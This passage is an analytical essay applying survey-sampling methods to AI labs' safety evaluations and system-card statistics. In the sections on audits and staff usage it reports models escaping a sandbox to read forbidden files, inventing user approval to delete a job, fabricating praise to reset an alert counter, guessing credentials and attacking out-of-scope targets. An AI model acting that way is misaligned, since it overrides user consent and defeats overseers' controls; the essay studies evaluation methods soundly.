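Exchangeability is harder to check. Weighting by topic assumes that an employee's conversation about personal advice is as likely to go wrong as a user's. An employee trying out an unreleased model may ask a tidy question about a hypothetical break-up, while a user going through one may write at length, leave out important facts and return several times. If those differences affect the failure rate, a weight of 6 only multiplies the wrong rate by a larger number. Finding out how much staff and users differ requires usage records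 as well as the test set. Elliott and Valliant say that in most applications it is impossible to verify that selection doesn't depend on the outcome.

Red-teamers choose prompts they think may cause a failure, so there is little doubt that failures are much more likely than other cases to enter the set, even within one topic. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 possible conversations about personal advice would fail. A skilled red-teamer finds 50 of these failures and also records 50 attempts that didn't cause a failure. The failure rate is 50% in the set, compared with 0.1% in the population. Weighting by topic, language or length won't correct this if the failures and the other attempts look alike on those variables, because they then receive the same weights.

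Weighting by outcome would correct the set, but nobody can calculate the weights without already knowing how many failures the population contained, which is the number the laboratory wanted to estimate. The population contained 100 failures. Each recorded failure had a 1 in 2 chance of entering the set, and each harmless case had a chance of about 1 in 1,998. Inverse-probability weighting would turn the 50 failures into 100 and the 50 harmless cases into 99,900, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%.

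A set like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is easier to correct, because its prompts were selected based on the failures of earlier models. Suppose a laboratory picks prompts on which one old model failed, and knows that these make up 0.1% of traffic. The new model fails on 30% of them, which adds 0.03 percentage points to its overall failure rate. To complete the estimate, the laboratory needs a random sample of the other 99.9%. If the new model fails on 0.02% of those prompts, its overall failure rate is about 0.05%. A set containing only the old model's failures violates positivity, because it excludes prompts that the old model handled well but the new model fails on.

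The mix of topics matters less in the staff example. If the true shares were 40% for personal advice and 30% for office work, rather than the reverse, the weighted rate would rise only from 0.47% to 0.54%. A new product aimed at a different audience could shift the mix much more. The laboratory's classifiers also make mistakes when sorting traffic by topic. Elliott and Valliant warn that treating estimated population shares as exact generally makes confidence intervals too narrow.

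### How well weighting has worked in opinion polls

In the best-known success of weighting, *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users, collected in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

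Wang and colleagues used MRP with sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which together define 176,256 cells. They took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. Their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote for the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result, and the average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, a group unlikely to be reached through a games console, the estimate was within a point of the 2012 exit poll. They did the analysis after the election, but used the 2008 exit polls so that it could in principle have been done during the campaign.

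Mercer explains the result using the three conditions. Party and past vote strongly predict voting, so people in the same cell were probably similar whether or not they owned an Xbox. Only 1% of the respondents were 65 or over, but the sample was so large that this was still about 3,400 people. The 2008 exit polls provided the composition of the electorate by party, information pollsters usually lack.

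No variable in safety testing is known to predict failures as well as past votes predict future ones. The nearest equivalent may be whether the previous model failed on the same prompt, although training can remove old failures and create new ones. Small groups are also a greater problem when failures are rare. A group that makes up 1% of a 2,000-conversation test set has only 20 conversations.

Weighting has been less successful in polls on a wider range of questions. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy of the Pew Research Center commissioned more than 30,000 interviews from three companies with online panels of volunteers. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and household size. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. They tried raking, matching (keeping the volunteers who most resemble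 members of a representative sample) and propensity weighting (estimating each volunteer's chance of being in the panel), alone and combined, but did not test MRP. The best result was an average error of 6 points, about 70% of the original error.

The choice of variables made more difference than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics removed a further 1.4 points of bias on average, while the more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. For political engagement, the subject closest to the added variables, the average error fell from 22.3 points before weighting to 10.6 after. On personal finances, the extra variables made the estimates slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error under raking from 1.8 points to 0.5, but left the average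 bias at 6.3 points.

In a later Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) applied the same weighting to three volunteer samples and to three panels recruited from random samples of home addresses. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the volunteer samples and 2.6 for the address-based panels. An acceptable overall average can hide large errors for particular groups. In the volunteer samples, the error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 but 2.6 for those aged 65 and over.

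Even with random recruitment and weights that accounted for volunteering and voter registration, all three address-based panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Selection caused only part of the error in the volunteer samples. Mercer and Lau attribute much of the error to respondents who made little effort to answer truthfully, which weighting cannot correct. About 8% of respondents in the volunteer samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the other panels.

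Weighting can also increase error. Mercer's slides cite a comparison of 17 online samples from 2013 in which 12 had larger errors after weighting. Mercer's dissertation, *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, used six measures of civic engagement to estimate how much of the error in ten volunteer surveys came from the failure of each of the three conditions. Most of it came from a lack of exchangeability, meaning that the volunteers differed from other people of the same age, sex, race, education and region. A doubly robust method tended to do best of the four it compared, with propensity weighting only slightly behind.

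For safety tests, the pattern of these errors is more informative than their size. A laboratory that weights staff conversations by topic and language is much like a pollster who weights by age and sex. Both use variables that are easy to record but may have little to do with why the sample differs from the population.

### What a laboratory would need to know

Each method requires different information about production traffic.

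| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | The chance that each case had of entering the test set |
| Post-stratification and MRP | The share of traffic in every combination of groups |
| Raking | Separate shares for topic, language, length and so on |
| Propensity and doubly robust methods | A random sample of conversations, labelled with the same variables as the test cases |

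American pollsters get much of this from the American Community Survey, a large public survey by the Census Bureau. But no single source had everything Mercer, Lau and Kennedy wanted, so they built an artificial population by statistically adding variables such as religion and party to the census data. A laboratory has an advantage here because its logs can record a conversation's topic, language, length and product together. It may also be able to count conversations by language or length even where its privacy rules prevent anyone from reading them.

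Outside evaluators have no comparable source of data. A published usage summary might list enough groups' shares for raking, but the shares for combinations of groups, the random samples of usage and the earlier models' failure rates in production are in the laboratory's records. An independent evaluator with 2,000 carefully written prompts cannot weight them to match a product's traffic unless the laboratory releases such figures.

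A laboratory that can run a deployment simulation on a random sample of production conversations may not need to weight its staff set. Elliott and Valliant likewise advise that, in surveys, adding volunteer data is probably not worthwhile when a sufficiently large random sample is available. Weighting is more useful when grading is expensive or the random sample is small. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2019) argues that random sampling may still be necessary to make an estimate valid, but can require far fewer resources when a large non-random sample is also available. The laboratory in the example could grade a few hundred randomly chosen user conversations about personal advice to check whether the 1% failure rate among staff also holds for users.

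## What laboratories say about the origin of their test prompts

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a laboratory's test sets from its system cards. A survey methodologist would look there for the facts expected in a pollster's methods statement: who wrote the prompts, where they came from, how many there are, what rule was used to select them, and what the reported rate is a share of. Anthropic and OpenAI usually explain the rate clearly but give much less information about authorship, numbers and selection.

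### Anthropic's harmful requests

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example of what a long and fairly candid card discloses, though Anthropic has since announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card's main harmlessness result comes from single requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's usage policy. Anthropic lists the seven languages used, says there are 16 policy areas, and defines the harmless response rate as the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Where it reports the result, it doesn't state how many prompts there are or who wrote them, and it refers readers to Claude Opus 5's card for most of the method. Internal policy experts write the specifications for simulated users in longer conversations, but Anthropic doesn't say alongside the single-request result whether they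 wrote those requests too.

The published margins of error give some indication of the number of prompts. Anthropic states that its election set has 300 harmful prompts. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to all but one (99.67%). The published margin of 0.66 percentage points is almost exactly what the standard 95% formula gives for one failure in 300. For the main set, the same formula implies about 3,600 independent responses behind the 94.67% without a system prompt (a margin of 0.73 points) and about 28,000 behind the 99.53% on claude.ai (0.08 points). Repeated runs or another way of calculating the margin could explain the difference, so the number of distinct prompts in the main set remains unknown.

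Both percentages apply only to harmful requests that resemble those in this set. Anthropic also ran the tests without the real-time probes and offline monitoring it uses after release, so the percentages don't measure the complete product.

The result also depends on how many prompts the set has on each topic. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.10% of harmful requests about child safety, 0.70% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm, and 4.31% of those about disordered eating. Its overall failure rate was 5.33%, so it must have failed more often on some other topics. Illegal substances is probably one of them, since it accounts for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then gave specific details of how to inject more safely.

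If Anthropic replaced a random fifth of the set with child safety requests, the harmless response rate for the same model would rise from 94.67% to about 95.7%. This increase is larger than the published margin, which doesn't include coverage error. Coverage error can therefore come from the choice of topics as well as from missing languages.

Anthropic also tests whether the model refuses harmless requests on the same topics. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. Anthropic chose requests on sensitive subjects, so the model probably wrongly refuses a much smaller share of all user messages.

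A few of Anthropic's tests do start from real traffic. To check the classifiers that block cyberattacks, it sampled conversations about finding software vulnerabilities that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test could not include requests the probes missed. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled a general mixture of cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This second sample is closer to what customers do, but the test measures how often the classifiers block legitimate work, not how often the model gives a harmful answer.

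### Simulated users and the automated audit

In Anthropic's longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 writes the simulated user's messages from the policy experts' specification, so the wording comes from a language model rather than a person. Each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of conversations without a system prompt, plus or minus 14 points, and 94% on claude.ai. About 47 independent conversations would give that 14-point margin.

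Anthropic's broadest test is its automated behavioural audit, which uses about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. An investigator model is given one description and probes the model under test by playing the user, setting the system prompt and inventing or running tools. Each model under test goes through about 4,100 sessions. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards acted as investigators, and Mythos 5 also judged the results on several dozen dimensions.

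The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, relevant or not. A conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content, so adding more finance scenarios would lower the average for sexual content. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values reflect the mix of scenarios and calls the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models".

It also lists seven blind spots, and several of them describe coverage error in all but name:

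- The scenarios do not come from the distribution of real deployments. Anthropic starts some sessions from real staff sessions, but only sparingly, partly because a transcript produced by one model is unnatural for another.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, where a model may take many turns to be talked into misbehaving.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents itself, which may not reproduce how several models behave together.
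- Most sessions are in English, so the scores give too little weight to misbehaviour that is more common in other languages.
- Scenarios with jailbreaks mostly look at misuse by the user and neglect subtler changes in the model's behaviour afterwards.
- Anthropic wants more scenarios in which the task is impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.
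- Flaws in the simulated environment can reveal the test to the model. This is measurement error rather than coverage error.

Anthropic had practical reasons to draw up such a list. Outside evaluators had caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations had not. In one, a partner's test allowed Fable 5.1 to send code to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to read. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5, a model already on the market, had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity. The audit may still have included the right kind of scenario, because 4,100 sessions could easily miss something that happens once in thousands of trials.

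Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check a near-final draft of the card's alignment section against many of the company's internal Slack channels. The model wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots "omits some internally identified gaps", including "thin scenario coverage for certain rare but serious behaviors". Anthropic replied that the internal discussion had mainly concerned behaviours so rare that no feasible number of sessions could characterise them, which it regards as a permanent limit of behavioural testing.

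The reply is partly right. Even if all 4,100 sessions were independent and clean, the rule of three would put the upper bound for that mix of scenarios at about 0.07%, which is far too high for a catastrophic behaviour. But thin scenario coverage is a different problem from rarity, because a behaviour that is rare across all traffic may be common in one unusual situation, and Anthropic could write more scenarios about it.

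The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the list of blind spots "importantly incomplete" because the audit is automated, with Mythos 5 both questioning the model and judging it. A survey has a similar problem when one person conducts every interview and codes the answers. Anything that Mythos 5 neither tests for nor recognises is missing from all 4,100 sessions, and running more sessions won't help. Mythos 5 also reviewed the draft, although in that role it could read what Anthropic's staff had written about the gaps.

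### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are part of its Production Benchmarks, which it first introduced with ChatGPT agent. The company created these benchmarks to replace a Standard set of requests for forbidden content, on which its recent models scored almost perfectly by August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Both sets covered several languages, but the new conversations had many more turns.

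OpenAI's description of the set has changed. In August 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data", but noted that it had designed the set to be harder. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026, it called them representative of "challenging examples from production data". The newer description is more accurate, because OpenAI built the set around its models' failures.

OpenAI gives the source of the prompts and the general selection rule, two of the five facts a methodologist would want. It doesn't name the earlier models whose failures it used, explain how it chose among those failures, or state how many prompts each category has.

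For extremism, the published scores do limit how many prompts the set could contain. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact paired McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which one model succeeded and the other failed. The older model scored 1.000 and the newer one 0.943, so the newer model failed on every such prompt. With *k* of them, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which first drops below 5% when *k* is 6. OpenAI found no significant difference, so the newer model failed on at most five prompts. Five failures at a rate of 5.7% means a set of at most about 88 prompts, assuming one response to each and the usual 5% threshold. Even with 88 prompts, chance alone gives a 95% margin of about five points either way.

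GPT-5.5 Instant's scores ranged from 70.3% safe responses for gore to 95.7% for non-violent illicit behaviour. Similar scores from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-5.5 Instant's 94.3% for extremism and Fable 5.1's 94.67%, are not evidence that the two models are equally safe. OpenAI took its prompts from cases its earlier models had handled poorly, while Anthropic spread its requests over its policy areas.

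OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the Production Benchmarks and is more explicit about what other sets are for. OpenAI built its tests for users under 18 from some of its most challenging production examples, and it warns that the results do not estimate how often the failures occur in typical use. It also does not treat a simulation based on its own staff's coding tasks as a direct measure of safety outside the company. For a fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would defeat past GPT models. Half the prompts in each part of the set came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data.

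The same card shows how much the wording of a test can affect a failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When AISI edited the rules to forbid internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Readers can't interpret either rate without knowing how AISI worded the rules. Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

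### Google and xAI

Google describes several kinds of testing in its documentation for developers. During development, teams run sets of hostile queries that target a particular policy. At the end of major milestones, a group outside the development team runs separate "assurance evaluations" on data it manages strictly, and passes only high-level findings back for use in training. Specialist teams also attack the models by hand. Keeping the assurance data separate makes it harder for developers to train a model, even accidentally, to pass the test, but it doesn't improve coverage, because a secret set can omit the same users as a public one.

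xAI, which develops the Grok models, works from imagined risks to test cases. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control, and gives the example of a terrorist group that wants help with chemical weapons. It then measures behaviours that would matter in such scenarios. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which covers serious crimes that the company's safety policy prohibits. Using the same test for both models makes them easier to compare, but any crime or way of asking that the first version left out is also missing from the second.

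### The laboratories' defence

Laboratories respond to complaints about coverage by saying that these sets have other purposes. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the company's testing as an effort to "stress test" its systems against its own policies and frameworks. Anthropic grades harmful requests strictly to see a wider variety of possible failures, and it chooses the audit scenarios it considers most informative or dangerous. OpenAI includes older models' scores to show relative performance.

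This is a sound defence of stress testing, because Anthropic can fix the model's tendency to add details about injection without knowing how many users ask about it. Anthropic also reports that the claude.ai system prompt already reduces the problem substantially.

There is also some evidence that comparisons between models can carry over to real use. OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on both a fixed set of prompts and a random sample of responses to real users. The main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on the fixed set. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users.

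A test set built from an older model's failures can favour a newer model. Suppose each model fails on 1% of user prompts, and half of those prompts are the same. On a set made only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100% of the time and the new one 50%, although users would see equally many failures from both. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak test for Astra, where it expected lower scores from two older models because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Comparisons are fairer between models that were not used to select the prompts.

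The same bias makes a bad result for a new model more convincing. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content, even though the test set would have favored the newer model if the older model's failures helped to shape it.

A ranking can also change with the product. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of Anthropic's harmful requests, 1.67 points more than Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 led, 99.53% to 98.54%. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error. A software company building on the bare model and a person using claude.ai would draw opposite conclusions from the same requests about which model is safer. If a system prompt can reverse the order, a different population of users might too.

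Comparisons across system cards are even weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their tests and rerun older models, so an older model's scores in a new card may differ from those they published at its launch. OpenAI advises against directly comparing Astra's results with scores from earlier cards.

Customers would benefit most if laboratories also reported the number of prompts and the failure rate in each policy area. A company that knows its own users' mix of harmful requests could then post-stratify the results for the areas the set covers. In the table below, "not stated" means the laboratory doesn't give the information where it reports the result.

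| Test set | Who wrote the prompts | Source | Number | Selection rule | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single harmful requests | Not stated | 16 policy areas, seven languages | Not stated | Harmful or clearly against the usage policy | 94.67% harmless without a system prompt, 99.53% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, harmful election requests | Not stated | Patterns in real usage | 300 | Against the usage policy | 99.67% harmless without a system prompt, 100% on claude.ai |
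| Anthropic, influence operations | Policy experts specify the user, Claude Opus 4.6 writes the messages | Harms listed in the usage policy | 16 scenarios, 160 conversations | Not stated | Share of conversations with appropriate behaviour throughout |
| Anthropic, automated audit | Unnamed authors write most scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant write the messages | Mostly hand-written scenarios, some real staff sessions | About 2,100 scenarios, 4,100 sessions | Situations that Anthropic considers most telling or dangerous | Average scores for comparing models |
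| OpenAI, Challenging Prompts for GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated | Production data | Not stated | Cases that earlier models handled poorly | 70.3% to 95.7% safe, depending on the category |

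## Staff usage as evidence about other users

Records of employees' own work with a model contain tasks somebody needed to finish, tools that change real files, and sessions long enough for small problems to build up, all of which are hard to write into a test. Anthropic found a case in its internal traffic where Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete a computing job and made up a quotation in which the user gave it. An experiment needed the computing power that the deletion would free, so the pressure to go ahead came from the task itself. In another case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had invented, had told it "well done Claude!"

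Staff records are also available early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 says the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Employees used it for research, model training, security and safeguards, and in some settings it ran without a human operator. The company also says it knows less about how people outside Anthropic use its models.

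### The rate among monitored completions

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), the clearest published rate from internal use. Where it reports the rate, Anthropic doesn't say how many completions came from employees' real work and how many from evaluations.

The split between evaluations and employee traffic matters because including evaluations could make the incident rate in real work look lower than it is. If the evaluations contained no incidents, every incident would have come from employee traffic. The table shows how high the rate in real work could be in that case.

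| Share of monitored completions that came from evaluations | Highest rate in real work consistent with 0.01% overall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% |

The overall figure could also overstate the rate in real work. Evaluations often put obstacles in front of a model on purpose, so they may have produced most of the incidents.

Sampling error is probably a minor problem here. Anthropic gives a tighter upper limit, 0.001% of completions, for a group of mostly harmless but erratic actions, and it describes two single cases and "a few" of a third kind. If these add up to at least five cases, there must have been more than 500,000 completions.

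Measuring incidents per completion makes them look rarer than they would to someone using a coding agent, which may produce hundreds of completions during one task. If incidents occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one, compared with 0.05% for a chat with five responses. In practice, incidents probably cluster in a few difficult sessions, which would lower the share of tasks affected.

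The rate also depends on how often the model encounters a restriction. It equals the share of completions in which a restriction stands in the way, multiplied by the share of those in which the model gets around it. An overall rate of 0.01% could mean that the model encounters a restriction in one completion in ten and gets around one restriction in a thousand, or that it encounters a restriction once in 10,000 completions and gets around every one. A customer whose badly configured permissions often block the model would see far more circumvention in the second case than in the first.

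Anthropic's training records show how much such a rate can vary with the mix of tasks. In a fixed set of training environments, a classifier never flagged Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, for misusing credentials. Over the full mix of environments, including newer ones, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. When Anthropic gave the model computer tasks that began at a login screen and supplied no password, the model tried to guess credentials every time. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because the classifier flagged only clear-cut misuse while the login test counted any guess. Still, staff who rarely meet an unexpected login screen would see almost none of this behaviour.

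The figure also covers only monitored completions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, announced that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of frontier models. Completions from before and after such a change come from different frames, so a rate can rise or fall because the frame has grown.

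Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 probably circumvents restrictions less often than Claude Mythos 5 did, but may be slightly more inclined to distort what the user wanted when it passes instructions to other agents. The company warns that the second difference may come from changes in its mitigations and in the instructions for those agents, rather than from the model.

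The 0.01% figure therefore describes the completions that Anthropic monitored internally, from both work and evaluations, under its own instructions and safeguards. It is a useful warning that these behaviours occur in real sessions. Using it as a forecast for customers would require assuming that restrictions come up about as often in their sessions as in this traffic, and that the model responds to them in the same way.

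### How employees differ from the public

Anthropic studied its own workforce in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), using a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and 200,000 internal transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. In the transcripts from August 2025, building new features accounted for about 37% of use, up from 14% six months earlier. People averaged about four messages per transcript. The model's longest unbroken run of actions averaged about 21 per transcript, more than double the February figure.

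Users of OpenAI's consumer product make very different requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that only about 4% were about programming. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

Claude's public users are closer to Anthropic's staff. In the September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations on the consumer site. The size of the mismatch between staff and customers therefore depends on which company's customers the claim covers.

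| | Anthropic staff | Public users |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly software work in the transcripts studied | On ChatGPT, nearly 80% practical guidance, information and writing |
| Expertise | Engineers and researchers at an AI laboratory | About a tenth of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching |
| Age | Working adults | People under 26 send nearly half of adults' messages on ChatGPT |
| Language | No published breakdown in the staff study | No breakdown in the ChatGPT study, but use grew faster in lower-income countries |
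| Emotional use | Outside the scope of coding transcripts | 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection |

Anthropic reported a similar figure in a 2025 study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship, which put such conversations at 2.9% of the total. These small percentages still represent a lot of use. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by the summer of 2025, so 1.9% would be close to 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. A year of coding logs might contain almost no such messages.

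The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between staff and other users, because some of the contrast is between products. Anthropic's transcripts come from a coding tool, and an engineer who uses Claude Code at work may ask a chatbot about a sick parent in the evening. A laboratory that relies on work logs still has the same gap in coverage, though, because those logs don't include the evening conversation.

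Suppose a laboratory has only coding logs and wants to know the failure rate for a product with ChatGPT's mix of messages, about 4% of which are about coding. If the model fails in 0.01% of coding responses and 0.05% of all others, the product's true failure rate is about 0.048%, nearly five times the rate in the logs. Weighting can't correct this error because the logs contain no cases from the other topics.

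Staff logs can also overstate a failure rate. A model answering a question about cooking has no permissions to get around and no jobs to delete, so the behaviours Anthropic counted are probably rarer in ordinary chat than in its own offices. Flattery about a bad decision and poor advice to someone in distress are probably more common in ordinary chat, where more users bring such problems to the model.

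Expertise affects both how often failures occur and what happens after them. An engineer who receives a false statement about a program can run the program to check it, so the log contains one error and a correction. A student who receives a false explanation of a historical event may believe it and base the next three questions on it, leaving four bad answers in the log and no complaint. A laboratory that learns about failures partly from colleagues' reports will therefore hear much more about failures like the engineer's.

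Staff logs are a much better guide to how business customers use coding agents, because the tasks, tools and session lengths are similar. These customers still have different code, different access rules and less knowledge of how the model tends to go wrong. Outsiders can rarely check how much these differences matter, because the laboratories hold both sets of records. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot that could help, in which the company worked with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

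### Thin records and small surveys

The amount of internal evidence varies between releases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. This makes it harder to compare releases for which monitoring found no instances of a behaviour. If monitoring finds none in a million independent completions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate at 3 per million. If it finds none in 100,000, the bound is ten times higher, although the system card could report in either case that monitoring had found nothing.

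A shorter period of use also leaves less time for unusual tasks to come up. Staff may spend the first week trying the new model on familiar problems and give it unattended work only once they trust it. Even a large number of completions could therefore cover only a small variety of situations.

Laboratories also ask employees what they think of a model. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model's scores on standard tasks had roughly reached the threshold Anthropic had set in advance, below which it could easily rule this out. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users in Claude Code. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role.

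Eighteen people is a very small sample of opinion. Even if they had been drawn at random from a large workforce, their unanimity would have been compatible with about 15% of colleagues holding the opposite view. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and again none thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The corresponding figure for that survey is about 17%.

That calculation may be irrelevant, because Anthropic wanted informed judgments about one fact rather than a measure of how opinion divides among its staff. People who use a model all day are likely to know where it fails, while a random sample would have included employees with little to say. On this view, the survey resembles a panel of expert witnesses, and choosing heavy users is sensible.

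But expert panels have their own selection problem. People may rely heavily on a coding agent because their work suits it, and their good results could make the model look more capable than it is elsewhere. They may also be skilled at filling the gaps in its work, which would make them especially aware that it still needs a human. These effects would bias their judgment in opposite directions, and 18 answers can't show which is stronger. The respondents also work for the company whose release depends on that judgment.

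The survey bears on the risk that AI will speed up AI research inside the laboratory, where the respondents' experience is directly relevant. None of this evidence concerns how often the model fails for users after deployment. An employee can judge whether Opus 4.5 could do a junior colleague's job without knowing how it answers a teenager's question about dieting.

Even for that question, outside reviewers have wanted more evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) wrote in its original review that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Its criticism applied to the whole case, which rested on more than employees' opinions. The reviewers had unusually good access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they also considered evidence from an earlier review,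 including a draft of an internal Anthropic review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Flags that follow work assignments

In a large review of contractors' conversations, the testers' jobs determined the numerator, the number of messages flagged as harmful. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the responses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 of these contractors produced about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period for harmful biological content.

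The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. They came from three sources:

| Source | Flagged transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 32% |
| Everything else | 62 | 5% |

About 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's teams or from people assigned to elicit dangerous answers. If the company had ordered twice as much red-teaming with the same results, the total would have risen by 378, or nearly a third, without any change in what the other contractors asked. The total would have been 378 lower if a different vendor had done the red-teaming on a separate platform.

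Dividing 1,197 by 133 million gives about one flag per 111,000 exchanges, but this is hard to interpret as a rate. Each flag applies to a transcript, which can contain many exchanges. If transcripts averaged five exchanges, the flag rate per transcript would be five times as high. If the 133 million exchanges exclude those of Anthropic's own teams, the 757 flags from those teams don't belong in the calculation.

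The remaining 62 flagged transcripts, about one for every 2.1 million exchanges, are more informative because nobody appears to have assigned them as attacks. Anthropic's staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations with potential for both harmless and harmful use. Reading all 62 removes sampling error for that group. For the red-teaming group, finding no clearly concerning misuse in a random sample of 30 still leaves an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such transcripts, or some 38 of the 378.

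Even the figure of 62 cannot be read as a rate among the public. Contractors log in to do paid tasks, often following instructions about what to discuss, and someone planning serious harm has reasons to behave differently on an employer's platform than on a private account. Anthropic could still use the review to settle whether people had misused this particular access, because the contractors were the target population for that question and the company searched all of their messages rather than a sample.

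### When staff are the population of interest

Some of the most serious risks that laboratories consider would arise from internal use of their models. A model with access to a laboratory's code and experiments might tamper with safety research, insert hidden flaws into software, or corrupt the training data of its successors. For these risks, the relevant users are employees and the agents they run, so conversations with the public would be an unrepresentative sample.

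In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model whose only users are Anthropic staff. It is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that employees use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. A complete log of staff sessions would cover all of its users, while a random sample of ChatGPT or Claude conversations would reveal nothing about how it behaves at work.

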